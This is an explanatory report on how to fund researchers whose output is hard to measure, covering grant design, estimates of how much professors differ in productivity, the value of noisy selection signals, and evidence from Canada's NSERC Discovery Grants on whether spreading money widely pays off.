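# Funding productive researchers when their output is hard to measure

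## The problem of funding research that is hard to measure

Governments, charities and companies pay for research, much of it through grants, which they pay out before the work begins and do not ask back if it fails. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had a budget of about $45 billion in 2022. The usual case for public funding comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that markets pay too little for knowledge. Anyone can copy a finding at almost no cost and other researchers can build on it for free, so whoever paid for it collects only part of its value. Under the modern grant system, scientists propose their own projects and other scientists review them. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) traces this system to officials of the US Public Health Service, who built it out of wartime research contracts in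 1946. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted grants in 1950, and the European Union set up a comparable body, the European Research Council, only in 2007.

A funder with $5 million and a hundred applicants could give each of them $50,000, or give ten of them $500,000 and the rest nothing. If all hundred would turn money into knowledge equally well, there would be little reason to choose among them. If some would do far more with it than others, funding the right ten could multiply what the $5 million buys, while funding the wrong ten could leave the funder worse off than equal shares would. The funder would therefore like to know each applicant's marginal return, meaning the extra knowledge that one more unit of money would bring. This differs somewhat from how good the applicant is, since an excellent theorist who already has all the money she can use may add nothing with another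 $500,000. The funder has no reliable way to find out the marginal return before it pays or, in many cases, for years afterwards.

### Why output is hard to see

Output is the knowledge a researcher produces, and productivity is how much output the researcher gets from a given amount of money and time. A laboratory of thirty people may have more output than a mathematician working alone but lower productivity. A proxy is something countable, such as papers or citations, that stands in for output. A biologist who splits one finding across four papers raises the proxy without raising output. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates that productivity differs very widely among American professors. It starts from the difficulty of defining a unit of knowledge, and quotes an older remark by the economists James Adams and Zvi Griliches that the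 scientific paper is "an elastic yardstick".

Research is hard to measure partly because its benefits can take years to appear. In 1969, with NSF support, Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze described *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium from Yellowstone National Park whose enzymes keep working through extreme changes of temperature. Nearly twenty years passed before Kary Mullis and the Cetus Corporation used those enzymes to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the method of copying DNA used in forensic and paternity testing. Azoulay and Li remark that until then, a critic could easily have cited the project as a prime example of wasteful spending.

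Citations do not solve the problem of delay, because they can come late too. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) measures this lateness with a "Sleeping Beauty" index. The index compares a paper's citation history with a straight line drawn from the number of citations it received in its year of publication to the number it received in its best year. Suppose a paper had no citations at first and peaked at 100 a year in its twentieth year. The line puts it at 50 in year ten. If it received only four that year, it was "asleep", and the index is positive. Nobody can draw the line until the peak has arrived, so a funder looking at citations in year three cannot tell a paper that will be heavily cited later from one that never will be.

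The value of research is also very unevenly spread. In the 1970s the NSF gave Ronald Rivest, a young assistant professor at MIT, a grant titled "concrete computational complexity". Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used it to develop the RSA algorithm, the encryption method that laid the foundation for secure commerce on the internet. Many other government-funded projects failed outright or added only a little to what people already knew. This makes it hard for a funder to learn from its own record. If one grant in a hundred leads to something major, a funder that makes twenty grants will see no major result about 82 per cent of the time. A funder whose grants are twice as likely to succeed will still see none about 67 per cent of the time, so an outsider could hardly tell the two apart from twenty grants each.

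Credit is also hard to assign. Gleevec, a drug for chronic myelogenous leukaemia, brought Novartis $4.65 billion in 2015. Its scientists looked for compounds that would block an overactive signalling molecule, tyrosine kinase. They knew to target it because researchers with NIH grants had spent the 1960s to the 1980s working out what a particular mutation does. Some of the grants that mattered were for the study of vascular disease. There is no obvious way to divide the drug's value among all these people.

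It is also hard to measure a grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. Azoulay and Li imagine a scientist who, two years after winning a grant, has trained three graduate students and published ten more articles. She might have published eight of the ten without the grant. Or the grant may have let her publish just ahead of a competitor with the same idea, in which case it helped her much more than it helped her field.

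Azoulay and Li judge that most of the proxies in use, and perhaps all, fail at least one criterion on a wish list that the economist Adam Jaffe drew up in 1998. On Jaffe's list, a good measure has much signal and little noise, and its errors are not correlated with other things the funder cares about. It has a known relation to the thing it stands in for, and that relation holds over time and across institutions and countries. It is also hard to manipulate, and it works for a single laboratory as well as for a whole field. Azoulay and Li suggest that funders collect several measures instead of relying on one.

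### What the applicant knows and what the recipient does

Even a funder that could measure output perfectly would have to choose whom to fund before any output existed. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) uses two terms from economics to describe what can go wrong.

Hidden information is what an applicant knows about a project or their own ability that the funder does not. For example, a chemist may know that the promising pilot result in her proposal appeared in only one of six attempts, while the reviewers see only a graph of the successful one. Hidden information makes it harder to choose recipients, because the funder may turn down a better project if it cannot tell which project is better.

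Hidden action is the problem of motivating recipients when the funder cannot observe what they do with the money. Once the same chemist has the grant, she may spend most of her time on another project she prefers. If no papers appear after three years, the funder cannot tell whether she was unlucky or neglected the funded work, since honest work on a hard question often produces nothing to publish.

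Hidden information and hidden action would do little harm if researchers and funders wanted exactly the same thing, but a researcher usually wants the grant even if someone else would use it better. Careful review before the award helps with hidden information, but even a perfect panel can do nothing about a recipient who later loses interest in the project. Checking on results afterwards helps with hidden action. If the funder has chosen a mediocre researcher with a mediocre idea, though, even perfect monitoring only ensures that the researcher works hard on it.

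### Four ways of giving money

Under **blanket funding**, everyone who passes a basic eligibility test gets an equal or nearly equal amount. The philosophers Krist Vaesen and Joel Katzav have proposed a pure version, in which all qualified researchers get equal shares. Neuroskeptic (2017), a pseudonymous science blogger, reports in *Should Research Funding Be Distributed Equally Among Scientists?* that they argue each researcher would still have enough to support their work and pay students and junior staff, but was not sure the logic held. Blanket funding is different from "block" funding, a lump sum that a government gives a university to spend as it sees fit.

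Under **competitive funding**, only the highest-ranked applicants get money. The European Research Council's Advanced Grants are especially selective, with about one application in ten succeeding.

**Categorical funding** is money that a funder reserves for a specific field, problem or group of recipients, such as malaria research or scientists in their first five years after a doctorate. The funder can distribute the money within that category by any method.

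A **microgrant** is a small award, from about $1,000 to about $100,000, that a funder makes quickly after light review. For example, under a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, a single officer in a government agency would decide whether to award a small, fast grant. The officer could ask colleagues or outside reviewers for advice but would be free to ignore it.

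The four names describe different features of a programme, so several can fit the same one. "Categorical" concerns who is eligible, "blanket" and "competitive" concern whether and how the funder ranks eligible people, and "microgrant" concerns the size of the award and the speed of the decision. The American energy research agency ARPA-E's SWITCHES programme, which funded work on high-voltage semiconductor devices, was both categorical and competitive because the agency fixed the topic and then asked for applications. If a foundation gave $20,000 each to the best ten of sixty malaria students two weeks after they applied, its programme would be categorical, competitive and a microgrant programme.

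Official classifications draw similar lines. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants-in-Aid Administration* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, separates how narrowly a recipient may use the money from how the agency distributes it, by formula or by competition. Larrue, Guellec and Sgard, writing for the OECD in 2018, use more scales, including how intense the competition is, whether the money goes to a project or a whole institution, and whether assessors look at plans or past results. They found that the old division between competitive and non-competitive money was becoming less clear in practice. In a 2017 survey, 31 of 51 countries reported schemes in which institutions, or parts of them, compete for several years of support. Two programmes described as competitive may therefore have little in common, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

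### Paying before and paying after

People who say that funders should reward productive researchers may mean either that money should go to the people expected to produce the most with it, or that researchers should be paid for what they have already produced. The two are easy to confuse because a track record is both evidence of future output and grounds for payment, but they can favor different people. For example, a seventy-year-old scientist who made a great discovery may be winding down her laboratory, while a twenty-eight-year-old has two papers and a very good idea. A funder paying for past results would owe the older scientist more, but a funder seeking future results might well prefer the younger. Paying for results also requires some way of counting them, which gives researchers a reason to work towards whatever the funder counts.

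Grants usually pay for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Prizes and patents pay for results, and each has a clear advantage over a grant. The sponsor of a prize pays nothing until somebody succeeds and doesn't have to predict who will, which removes much of the problem of hidden information. Researchers also can't take the money and then neglect the work. When Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, more than 2,000 teams entered, far more than any grant programme could have supported. The Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, went to Andrew Wiles in 1997.

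Both prizes depended on somebody being able to say beforehand what would count as winning. Netflix had a single number to improve and a large set of data for the teams to practise on. Mathematicians knew what a proof of the theorem would have to establish. Nobody could have written the rules of a prize for finding *Thermus aquaticus*, because nobody knew there was anything in particular to find. Azoulay and Li make this one of two conditions that favour grants. The other is that the discoverer cannot collect most of the value of a discovery, or that society would rather they did not. Crossing the two conditions gives each instrument its natural place:

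| | The funder can specify the result in advance | Nobody can specify the result in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **The discoverer can collect much of the value** | Research contract | Patent |
| **The discoverer cannot, or should not** | Prize | Grant |

Patents let inventors choose their own problems, but they steer effort towards what customers will pay for, and the monopoly they grant raises prices. Azoulay and Li mention Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a rare childhood disorder that came to market in 2019 at $2.1 million per patient.

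Money from prizes and patents arrives after the bills for equipment and salaries, so these rewards suit people who can afford to wait and to lose. A junior scientist who needs a laboratory cannot pay for it with a prize she may win in ten years. Training also needs money up front. Sergey Brin was living on an NSF fellowship when he and Larry Page built the search engine that became Google, and it is hard to see what prize could have replaced that fellowship. The case for grants seems persuasive, but it rests more on reasoning and examples than on measurement. Carnehl and colleagues found no formal economic analysis that compares grants with the other instruments.

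A funder can also combine the bet and the payment by making the next grant depend on the last one, as in staged funding. Carnehl and colleagues restate a model by Maurer and Scotchmer (2004) in which this eases both of the hidden problems together. Every newcomer gets one grant, and afterwards only those who did the work get another. Let *v* be what a grant is worth to the researcher, *κ* what the work costs them in effort, *λ* their chance of having an idea worth funding in any later period, and *r* the rate at which they discount the future. A researcher who shirks enjoys *v* once. One who works gets *v* − *κ* now and can expect further grants worth *λ*(*v* − *κ*)/*r*. Working is the better choice when

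*λ* ≥ *rκ* / (*v* − *κ*).

With *v* at 10, *κ* at 4 and *r* at 0.1, anyone with at least a 7 per cent chance of a good idea per period will work. If *κ*, the cost of effort, is 8 instead, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. People who expect to have ideas therefore work and keep their funding, and the rest take one grant and drop out. But in the model, the funder learns at the end of every period whether the researcher did the work. Carnehl and colleagues call this assumption of perfect monitoring somewhat stringent. It leaves out most of the difficulty of funding research whose results take twenty years to show.

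### Four questions for any scheme

No instrument removes the uncertainty, so the practical approach is to compare funding schemes by how they work under it. Funders and their critics argue mostly about four questions.

Whether the money reaches productive people depends on how much applicants differ in productivity and how well the funder can tell them apart. If the funder cannot tell them apart at all, ranking them works no better than choosing at random.

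Choosing which projects to fund takes time that applicants and reviewers could have spent on research, because applicants have to write proposals and reviewers have to read them. Azoulay and Li cite the complaint that much of the effort behind unsuccessful proposals is wasted.

Applicants may get better at writing proposals without getting better at science, or choose projects that will show results before the renewal date.

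Azoulay and Li cite evidence that expert reviewers sometimes filter out the most novel proposals. If a few projects produce most of the value, a funding scheme that improves the typical grant but loses two or three unusual projects may be worse overall, and the funder would probably never find out.

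## How much researchers differ in productivity

Counts of papers have long suggested that some researchers produce far more than others. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb, the number of authors falls with the square of the number of papers they write, so for every hundred people who write one paper, about twenty-five write two and one writes ten. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024), a study of Polish scientists, starts from the same pattern.

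Such counts don't adjust for how much money and time each person had. In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) found that measuring American professors by papers per year and by papers per hour of research can give substantially different results, because their research time varies so much. Bertolotti and colleagues ask professors how much salary they would give up for research money, which avoids counting output.

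### What a pay cut reveals

In the simplest case, a producer turns an input *X* into output *Y* = *αX*, where *α* is her productivity. She sells each unit of output at a price *p*. Obtaining the input costs her *X*^*c*, with *c* greater than 1, so each further unit is harder to get than the last. An outsider, who knows *p* but cannot see *Y*, *α* or *c*, offers her one extra unit of input and asks for the most she would pay for it. Her willingness to pay, WTP, is the amount that leaves her exactly as well off with the extra unit as without it:

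max over *X* of [*pαX* − *X*^*c*] = max over *X* of [*pα*(*X* + 1) − *X*^*c* − WTP].

The extra unit brings in *pα* however much input she buys elsewhere, so she chooses the same *X* on both sides. Everything cancels except *pα* and WTP, which leaves

*α* = WTP / *p*.

Suppose a unit of output sells for $2. A producer who would pay up to $6 for the extra input expects it to yield three units of output, and one who would pay up to $60 expects thirty. An outsider who knows what each would pay can work out these expectations without counting any output.

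A researcher's offer for more of an input can reveal her productivity only if the input gets harder to obtain as she acquires more of it. If a chemist could buy any amount of a reagent at $50 a bottle, she would never offer more than $50 for another bottle, however good her research was. Her answer would reveal only the shop price. Research money is harder to get, because a professor who wants more of it has to spend more time raising it.

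Professors do not sell knowledge at a known price either, so Bertolotti and colleagues replace profit with a professor's satisfaction from salary, from the knowledge she produces and from free time. She produces knowledge according to

*Y* = *α* *B*^*γ* *R*^(1−*γ*),

where *B* is her research budget, *R* is her research time and *γ* measures how far her work depends on money rather than time. Their estimates of *γ* are highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences.

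The survey presented each professor with four hypothetical five-year offers. Two offered more guaranteed research funding, $250,000 or $1 million, for a lower salary. A third removed all administrative duties, also for a lower salary, and the last added twenty hours of administrative duties a month for a higher salary. Professors gave the lowest salary they would accept for each offer. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administrative work. At 10 cents per dollar, a professor would take a pay cut of about $20,000 a year to get the $1 million.

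A professor might accept a large pay cut because she has a rich spouse or hates writing grant applications, so Bertolotti and colleagues do not infer her productivity directly from her answers. They first use everyone's answers to estimate how much professors value salary, knowledge and free time, letting these tastes vary with an index of age, rank, household, type of research and other characteristics. They then calculate the productivity, *α*, that would make each professor's planned working hours worthwhile, given her budget. The method will still overestimate the productivity of a professor who enjoys her work more than the index predicts, because she will work longer hours.

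The answers come from a survey of professors at the 158 American institutions that spend the most on research. Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers and colleagues emailed about 131,000 of them, and 3.3 per cent completed it. Bertolotti and colleagues use 4,003 of these responses. The low response rate is worrying, but the respondents' publications, citations and grants were within a few per cent of the wider population's. The main difference was that medical school professors were less likely to reply. Myers and colleagues also varied the incentives and reminders at random, which allowed a test of whether people who needed more persuading valued research money differently. There was little sign that they did. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2026) have since made an anonymised version of the data public in *The national survey of academic researchers*.

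### How wide the spread is

Within major fields such as the natural sciences, a professor at the 90th percentile of estimated productivity is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio falls to about 29 after Bertolotti and colleagues control for narrower fields and other differences between professors. Manufacturing firms, for which economists have much better data, usually show ratios between 1.5 and 5. Individual workers in some skilled jobs may differ more than firms do. A 1968 study of programmers found that some were about ten times as fast as others.

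Field-adjusted citations have a 90/10 ratio of 56 among the same professors, so the estimate of 29 is at least plausible in size. Professors with higher estimated productivity also tend to publish more, but the estimates and a set of control variables together explain at most a fifth of the variation in publications. Papers may just be a poor proxy for productivity. Even so, no outside measure closely confirms the estimate.

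The estimates also describe what professors believe they could produce, which may differ from what they do produce. The ratio would not change if every professor overrated herself by half, but if some overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, their beliefs could vary much more than their real productivity does.

There is some evidence that researchers know things about their own work that reviewers miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compares authors' rankings of their own submissions to a 2023 machine learning conference with reviewers' scores. Over the next sixteen months, the papers that authors ranked highly drew more citations than those they ranked low, even when review scores were similar. But researchers can rank their own papers more easily than they can compare themselves with strangers, and the ratio of 29 depends on comparisons between people.

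Bertolotti and colleagues also cannot separate a professor's ability from the advantages she has accumulated. Her *α* reflects her current laboratory, students and reputation, some of which may have come from an early grant. If the spread in *α* is mostly due to ability, a funder should look for able people. If much of it is due to accumulated advantage, the funder could make more people productive by supporting them early, and a young applicant's low productivity would be a weak reason to turn her down.

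### Moving the same money around

Bertolotti and colleagues estimate what the spread would be worth to a funder by imagining a planner who knows every professor's productivity and can move guaranteed funding and administrative duties between professors. The planner keeps the money within each major field and spends no more than before. Professors then adjust their own hours. In this calculation, total output rises by 130 to 160 per cent, depending on the planner's goal and the controls. Nearly all of the gain comes from moving the money, since moving only the duties raises output by about 1 per cent.

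Adding money without changing anyone's share could produce the same gain. If every professor's guaranteed funding grew by the same percentage, total research budgets would have to rise by about 41 per cent, or $60,000 per professor a year. That is about $14.4 billion a year across all the professors in the survey's target population.

A 41 per cent increase in money could produce 160 per cent more output partly because professors with more guaranteed funding spend less time raising money and more time on research. The increase also happens to raise budgets most, in percentage terms, for people whose work depends most on money. If professors did not change how they used their time, the equivalent sum would be about $30 billion, so the dollar figure depends heavily on a guess about their behaviour. It also depends on the sample, in which each respondent represents about sixty professors.

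The planner's improved allocation is about as unequal as the present one, though the standard deviation of budgets falls by 18 to 20 per cent. About a quarter of the money moves between professors, but this mostly changes who has the large budgets and hardly affects how large they are. If one professor has $500,000 and another has $50,000, swapping their budgets could raise output a great deal and leave inequality unchanged. The planner does not give everything to the best professor because returns diminish as grants grow, and because some very productive people do work that needs little money.

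When the planner would give one professor a dollar more than another, that professor already has, on average, about 99 cents more, so Bertolotti and colleagues call the current system moderately efficient. But for individual professors, the typical gap between the actual and the ideal budget is about $70,000 a year, roughly half the average budget.

A funder would have trouble identifying these people from their CVs. The ideal budgets alone account for 65 per cent of the variation in actual budgets, and adding rank, tenure, age, gender, type of research and similar facts raises this only to 69 per cent. Women have roughly $10,000 a year less than the model implies they should, while professors with many recent papers and citations have somewhat more than it implies. Giving more weight to publication counts might therefore make the allocation worse.

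Bertolotti and colleagues treat both the spread and the gains as plausible upper bounds. Nobody in the survey actually gave up any salary, and the funding questions offered only increases, whereas the planner would have to cut some professors' budgets. The model also covers a single period, so it leaves out the possibility that a grant today makes someone more productive later. The largest practical obstacle is that real funders don't have the planner's information.

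### What a noisy signal is worth

Funders have to rely on signals such as a reviewer's score, an interview or a publication record. The value of a weak signal depends on how much researchers differ in productivity. The following example uses this report's own arithmetic, not results from a study.

Suppose that productivity is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve, and that the 90/10 ratio is 29. In a bell curve the 90th and 10th percentiles lie 2.563 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of log productivity is *σ* = ln 29 / 2.563, or about 1.31. The funder gives money to the tenth of applicants with the highest signal, and the signal has a correlation of *ρ* with log productivity. The average productivity of the chosen group, divided by the average for all applicants, is then

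Φ(*ρσ* − 1.282) / 0.1,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and 1.282 is the cut-off for the top tenth. With *ρ* at 0.6, the bracket comes to about −0.49. About 31 per cent of the curve lies below that point, so the chosen group is 3.1 times as productive as the average applicant. The last column repeats the calculation for a 90/10 ratio of 5, the top of the usual range for manufacturing firms.

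| Correlation between signal and log productivity | Chosen group's productivity relative to average, if the 90/10 ratio is 29 | The same, if the ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 (perfect) | 5.1 | 2.6 |

A signal with a correlation of 0.2 is poor, explaining only 4 per cent of the variation in log productivity. With a ratio of 29, it still gives the funder a group about 50 per cent more productive than average. With a ratio of 5, the gain is only about 25 per cent, and even perfect knowledge gains less than a signal with a correlation of 0.6 does at a ratio of 29. So if the true spread is well below the upper bound, careful selection is worth much less than the first column of results suggests.

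The lognormal shape is a reasonable but uncertain assumption. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) reports that a lognormal curve fits the publication counts of a group of highly productive researchers much better than a power law, which has a heavier upper tail. But Bertolotti and colleagues find a power law among the top fifth of their productivity estimates, so the example may understate how productive the very best researchers can be. The example also implies that the top tenth of researchers account for about 51 per cent of everyone's combined productivity. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) finds that in fields such as medicine and physics, the top tenth of authors often produce more than half of all papers, weighted by journal prestige. The match is only rough, because those authors may also have had larger budgets and more time.

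The example leaves out diminishing returns to larger grants, so it overstates what a funder gains by giving all the money to a tenth of the applicants. It also leaves out the work of writing and reviewing proposals. With a signal of 0.2, the advantage over funding applicants at random would disappear if that work used up about a third of the money's value under the wide spread, or about a fifth under the narrow one.

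## Funding nearly everyone through Canada's Discovery Grants

If selecting researchers is costly and the signals of their productivity are weak, a funder may do better to be less selective. Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) has long done something close to this through its largest programme, the Discovery Grants, which pays for basic research in science and engineering. In 2025 the programme funded 63 per cent of applicants.

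### How the programme works

NSERC's *Discovery Grants program (individual)* allows faculty at Canadian universities to apply for a grant. Each may hold one at a time, usually for five years. NSERC calls the awards "grants in aid" because they are not meant to cover the full cost of a research programme. Recipients may drop their proposed work and follow a new interest, as long as it stays within the natural sciences and engineering.

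Under NSERC's *Discovery Grants peer review manual 2025-26* (2025), a committee of scientists and engineers rates each application on the excellence of the researcher, the merit of the proposal and the training of students and staff. Each rating is one of six levels, from "exceptional" to "insufficient", and an application with any "insufficient" rating gets no money. Applications with the same overall rating go into one "bin", and NSERC decides how much each bin receives once it knows the number of applications in it and the size of the budget.

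Merit therefore affects the size of a grant as well as whether a researcher gets one, but grant sizes do not vary much. In results presented to universities, NSERC (2025) reported an average award of C$46,967 a year and a minimum of about C$31,000. The average recipient gets only about 50% more than the lowest-rated successful applicant, whereas estimates of productivity can differ by a factor of 29.

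| Applicants in 2025 | Applications | Success rate | Average grant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers | 889 | 57% | C$38,110 |
| Established, renewing a first grant | 472 | 69% | C$48,649 |
| Established, renewing a later grant | 1,227 | 81% | C$51,559 |
| Established, holding no grant | 787 | 38% | C$44,809 |
| All | 3,375 | 63% | C$46,967 |

The overall success rate understates how widely the money spreads, because most grant holders do not apply in any given year. If every grant lasted five years and every competition had the same results as 2025, about 8,500 people would be partway through a grant when another 3,375 applied. Of those applicants, 2,125 would succeed, so roughly 89 per cent of everyone who held or applied for a grant would then have one. This figure excludes professors who have given up applying.

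The result is close to blanket funding, but NSERC still runs a competition. It rejected 1,250 applicants in 2025, and established researchers without a grant had less than a 50% chance of getting one. It also needed more than 8,200 reviewers and committee members to handle about 7,100 applications across its research and scholarship programmes.

The programme used to rely more on applicants' past grants. NSERC introduced a new rating system in 2009 partly to reduce that reliance, according to Research Money's *Success rates down as NSERC announces results of overhauled DGP competition* (2009). Mathematicians' success rate fell from 77 per cent in 2008 to 64 per cent in 2009 and 62 per cent in 2010, Research Money's *Success rates continue downward spiral with latest NSERC Discovery Grants competition* (2010) reported.

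It is less clear whether the money has since become more concentrated. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) examined NSERC awards from 2001 to 2024. Total funding rose while the number of funded projects fell, especially after 2017, which Parhizkari and Ghiasi say may mean the money is going to fewer researchers. But their totals include industry partnerships and student training as well as Discovery Grants, so a cut in small training awards could produce the same pattern. They also did not measure the best-funded researchers' share of the money.

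The Discovery Grants alone show no such fall. NSERC's *2013 Competition Statistics* (2013) lists 2,026 awards, and there were 2,125 in 2025. A 2026 news release, NSERC's *Minister Joly announces over $630 million federal investment in Canadian research*, gives 2,312. The average grant rose from C$33,472 to about C$47,000 over the same years, without adjusting for inflation. Parhizkari and Ghiasi's evidence is stronger on movement between subjects. They find that Discovery funding shifted towards medical sciences and energy technology, and slightly away from chemistry, between the earlier and later halves of the period.

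### What larger grants bought

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested whether researchers with larger Discovery Grants had more to show for them. They took 374 people who won grants in the 2002 competition: 126 in animal biology, 109 in chemistry and 139 in ecology and evolution. For each, they added up four years of NSERC money and counted papers, citations, citations to the single most-cited paper, and papers among roughly the top 5 per cent in the field. They then fitted the curve

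*I* = *aF*^*b*,

where *I* is one of these measures of impact, *F* is funding, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 1, a researcher with twice the money has twice the impact. If *b* is 0.4, she has only 32 per cent more, so her impact per dollar is about a third lower.

For papers, *b* was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.84 in chemistry and 0.39 in ecology. For papers in the top 5 per cent, it was 0.22, 0.22 and 0.43 respectively. Funding explained only 3 to 28 per cent of the differences in impact between researchers. Fortin and Currie conclude that many small grants buy more impact than a few big ones.

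Their data are less clear-cut than that conclusion. Five of the twelve main estimates of *b* are statistically indistinguishable from 1, including all three for citations, and the one for citations in chemistry is 1.14. There may also be a threshold, between C$16,000 and C$25,000 a year, below which more money made no difference. When Fortin and Currie looked only at researchers above it, *b* for papers rose to 0.98 in biology and 1.12 in chemistry. In those two cases, the low returns seem to come mostly from very small grants, which counts against an argument for small grants. However, they placed the thresholds by eye and had too little data to confirm them.

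They also compared one researcher on a double-sized grant with two researchers on average grants. The pair produced 20 per cent more high-impact papers, and the better-funded researcher's best paper drew 14 per cent fewer citations on average than the pair's best. The better-funded researcher's best paper should attract 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of any one average colleague, but individual results vary so much that the best paper from two such colleagues usually attracts more.

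The slope compares different researchers, so it doesn't measure the effect of giving one researcher more money. NSERC gives larger grants to researchers whose records impress its committees. If these researchers would have published more anyway, the slope overstates the effect of the money, and the true returns are even lower than they appear.

Other errors have the opposite effect. An ecologist may have a large grant because she has to hire a boat. She may publish no more than a colleague who needs only a computer, but she might publish nothing if NSERC halved her grant. Fortin and Currie expect this problem to be small because NSERC treats most applicants as having normal costs.

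Money from other sources is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a chemist has C$200,000 from other sources and her output is proportional to her total budget. Doubling her Discovery Grant from C$30,000 to C$60,000 raises her budget and output by only 13 per cent. An analyst who saw only the NSERC grant would find steeply diminishing returns even though there were none. Fortin and Currie argue that money from other sources would change their conclusions only if it went mainly to people with small NSERC grants. That seems too strong, because money unrelated to the size of the NSERC grant would also flatten the slope. However, they note that NSERC is the main or only source of operating money for many researchers in basic science.

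Better evidence comes from following the same researchers over time. Those whose grants grew in the second half of the decade did not, on average, publish more than before. This comparison removes lasting differences between researchers, such as talent or the cost of their field. Researchers who also held grants from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which are typically much larger, had no more impact than those who did not. Both findings suggest that extra money did little. But nobody assigned the extra money at random, and four years may be too short for it to show up in papers.

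### The argument for spreading the money

The case for spreading money widely has three premises: each additional dollar yields less as a researcher's grant grows, funders cannot predict well who will use money best, and choosing among applicants is expensive.

Diminishing returns have the most evidence behind them. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. They found that most of the arguments favoured dispersal, and that many studies showed flat or diminishing returns to grant size. Most of these studies compare researchers whom funders had already sorted, so many can share the same bias.

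Ohniwa and colleagues (2023) used a different proxy in their study of Japanese grants in life science and medicine since 1991. They counted how often recipients published on newly emerging topics. Researchers with larger grants produced more of this work, but the smallest grants, below 5 million yen a year, produced the most per yen. Schemes that gave small sums to a wide range of researchers without outstanding records also produced more per yen. Publishing on emerging topics is arguably closer to what funders of basic research want than publishing many papers, though an emerging topic can be merely fashionable.

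Even if every researcher has diminishing returns to funding, equal shares are best only if researchers are alike. Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, show this with six mathematicians and theoretical physicists, randomly chosen from the winners of an Austrian grant of up to €1.2 million over six years. They counted each person's papers in the six years before the award and the six years after it, and assumed that the only funding in the earlier period was a postdoctoral salary. They then fitted a curve to each researcher's two points, *g*(*x*) = *Ax*^*α*, where *x* is money and *g* is papers. Every *α* fell between 0 and 1, so all six had diminishing returns.

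If a funder divides €7.2 million equally among the six, the fitted curves imply about 184 papers, compared with 225 under the best possible split. With €100 million, the gap widens to 592 against 886. The split is best when the last euro given to each of the six brings the same number of extra papers, so *αAx*^(*α*−1) is equal for all of them. The last two columns below are calculated from their fitted curves.

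| Researcher | *α* | Papers with €1.2 million | Best share of €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 20 | €1.6 million |
| 2 | 0.45 | 11 | €0.9 million |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37 | €1.1 million |
| 4 | 0.42 | 55 | €12 million |
| 5 | 0.44 | 14 | €1.3 million |
| 6 | 0.62 | 47 | €83 million |

Researcher 4 publishes the most on a standard grant, but researcher 6 should get most of the money because her returns diminish more slowly. A committee that chose by number of papers would pick researcher 4 instead. Researcher 3 is also very productive but has almost no use for more money.

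There is little reason to trust the numbers themselves. Navascués and Budroni call the paper count a terrible measure. Each curve is based on two points, and the €83 million is about seventy times the largest grant in the data. The method also counts any increase in papers that would have come with age and experience as an effect of the grant.

The example is more useful for showing that the funder would need to know *A* and *α* for every researcher. Navascués and Budroni assume that neither funders nor scientists know these values. Their method instead gives each researcher, in every round, a share of the budget proportional to their output in the previous round. After many rounds, everyone produces the same number of papers per euro, and the six researchers reach 861 papers, 97 per cent of the maximum. The method needs no proposals, but it does need an agreed measure of output and curves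 that stay fairly stable.

A funder that rewards past funding as well as past output does much worse in their model. Among identical researchers, whoever starts with slightly more funding ends up with all of it. With a hundred researchers and an *α* of 0.5, total output falls to a tenth of what equal shares would give.

The premise that funders predict poorly is only partly right. Fortin and Currie found no sign that NSERC could pick out researchers who were about to become more productive, but in the same data, impact in one four-year period was the best predictor of impact in the next. Funders can therefore predict who will publish a lot. They have much more trouble predicting who would publish more with more money, which is the difference between researchers 4 and 6.

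The same finding weakens another of Fortin and Currie's arguments, that each grant is an experiment, so more grants mean more chances of a major result. This argument works best if success is mostly luck. If the same people keep doing well, grants don't all have the same chance of a major result, and an extra grant to someone with a poor record is worth less than an average one.

Researchers have disputed how much it costs to select Discovery Grant recipients. Gordon and Poulin (2009) estimated that preparing and reviewing an application cost C$40,000 in 2007. The average grant was then about C$30,000 a year, so they argued that Canada could give every qualified researcher a baseline grant for the same money. Roorda (2009) replied that review actually cost less than 5 per cent of the proposed baseline grant.

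Even if Gordon and Poulin's figure is right, their comparison has two problems. A successful application normally brings five years of funding, so C$40,000 comes to C$8,000 a year. Much of the cost is also professors' time. Abolishing the competition would give professors back valuable hours, but NSERC could not use those hours to fund grants.

The cost per application still matters a great deal. The 2025 awards come to about C$500 million over five years. At C$40,000 for each of the 3,375 applications, selection would cost the equivalent of 27 per cent of that. If Roorda's figure means about C$1,500 an application, the share is 1 per cent. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, an essay on equal funding and lotteries, cites an evaluation that put the cost of applying to Canada's health research agency at C$14,000, which would make the share about 9 per cent. None of these figures allows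 for inflation.

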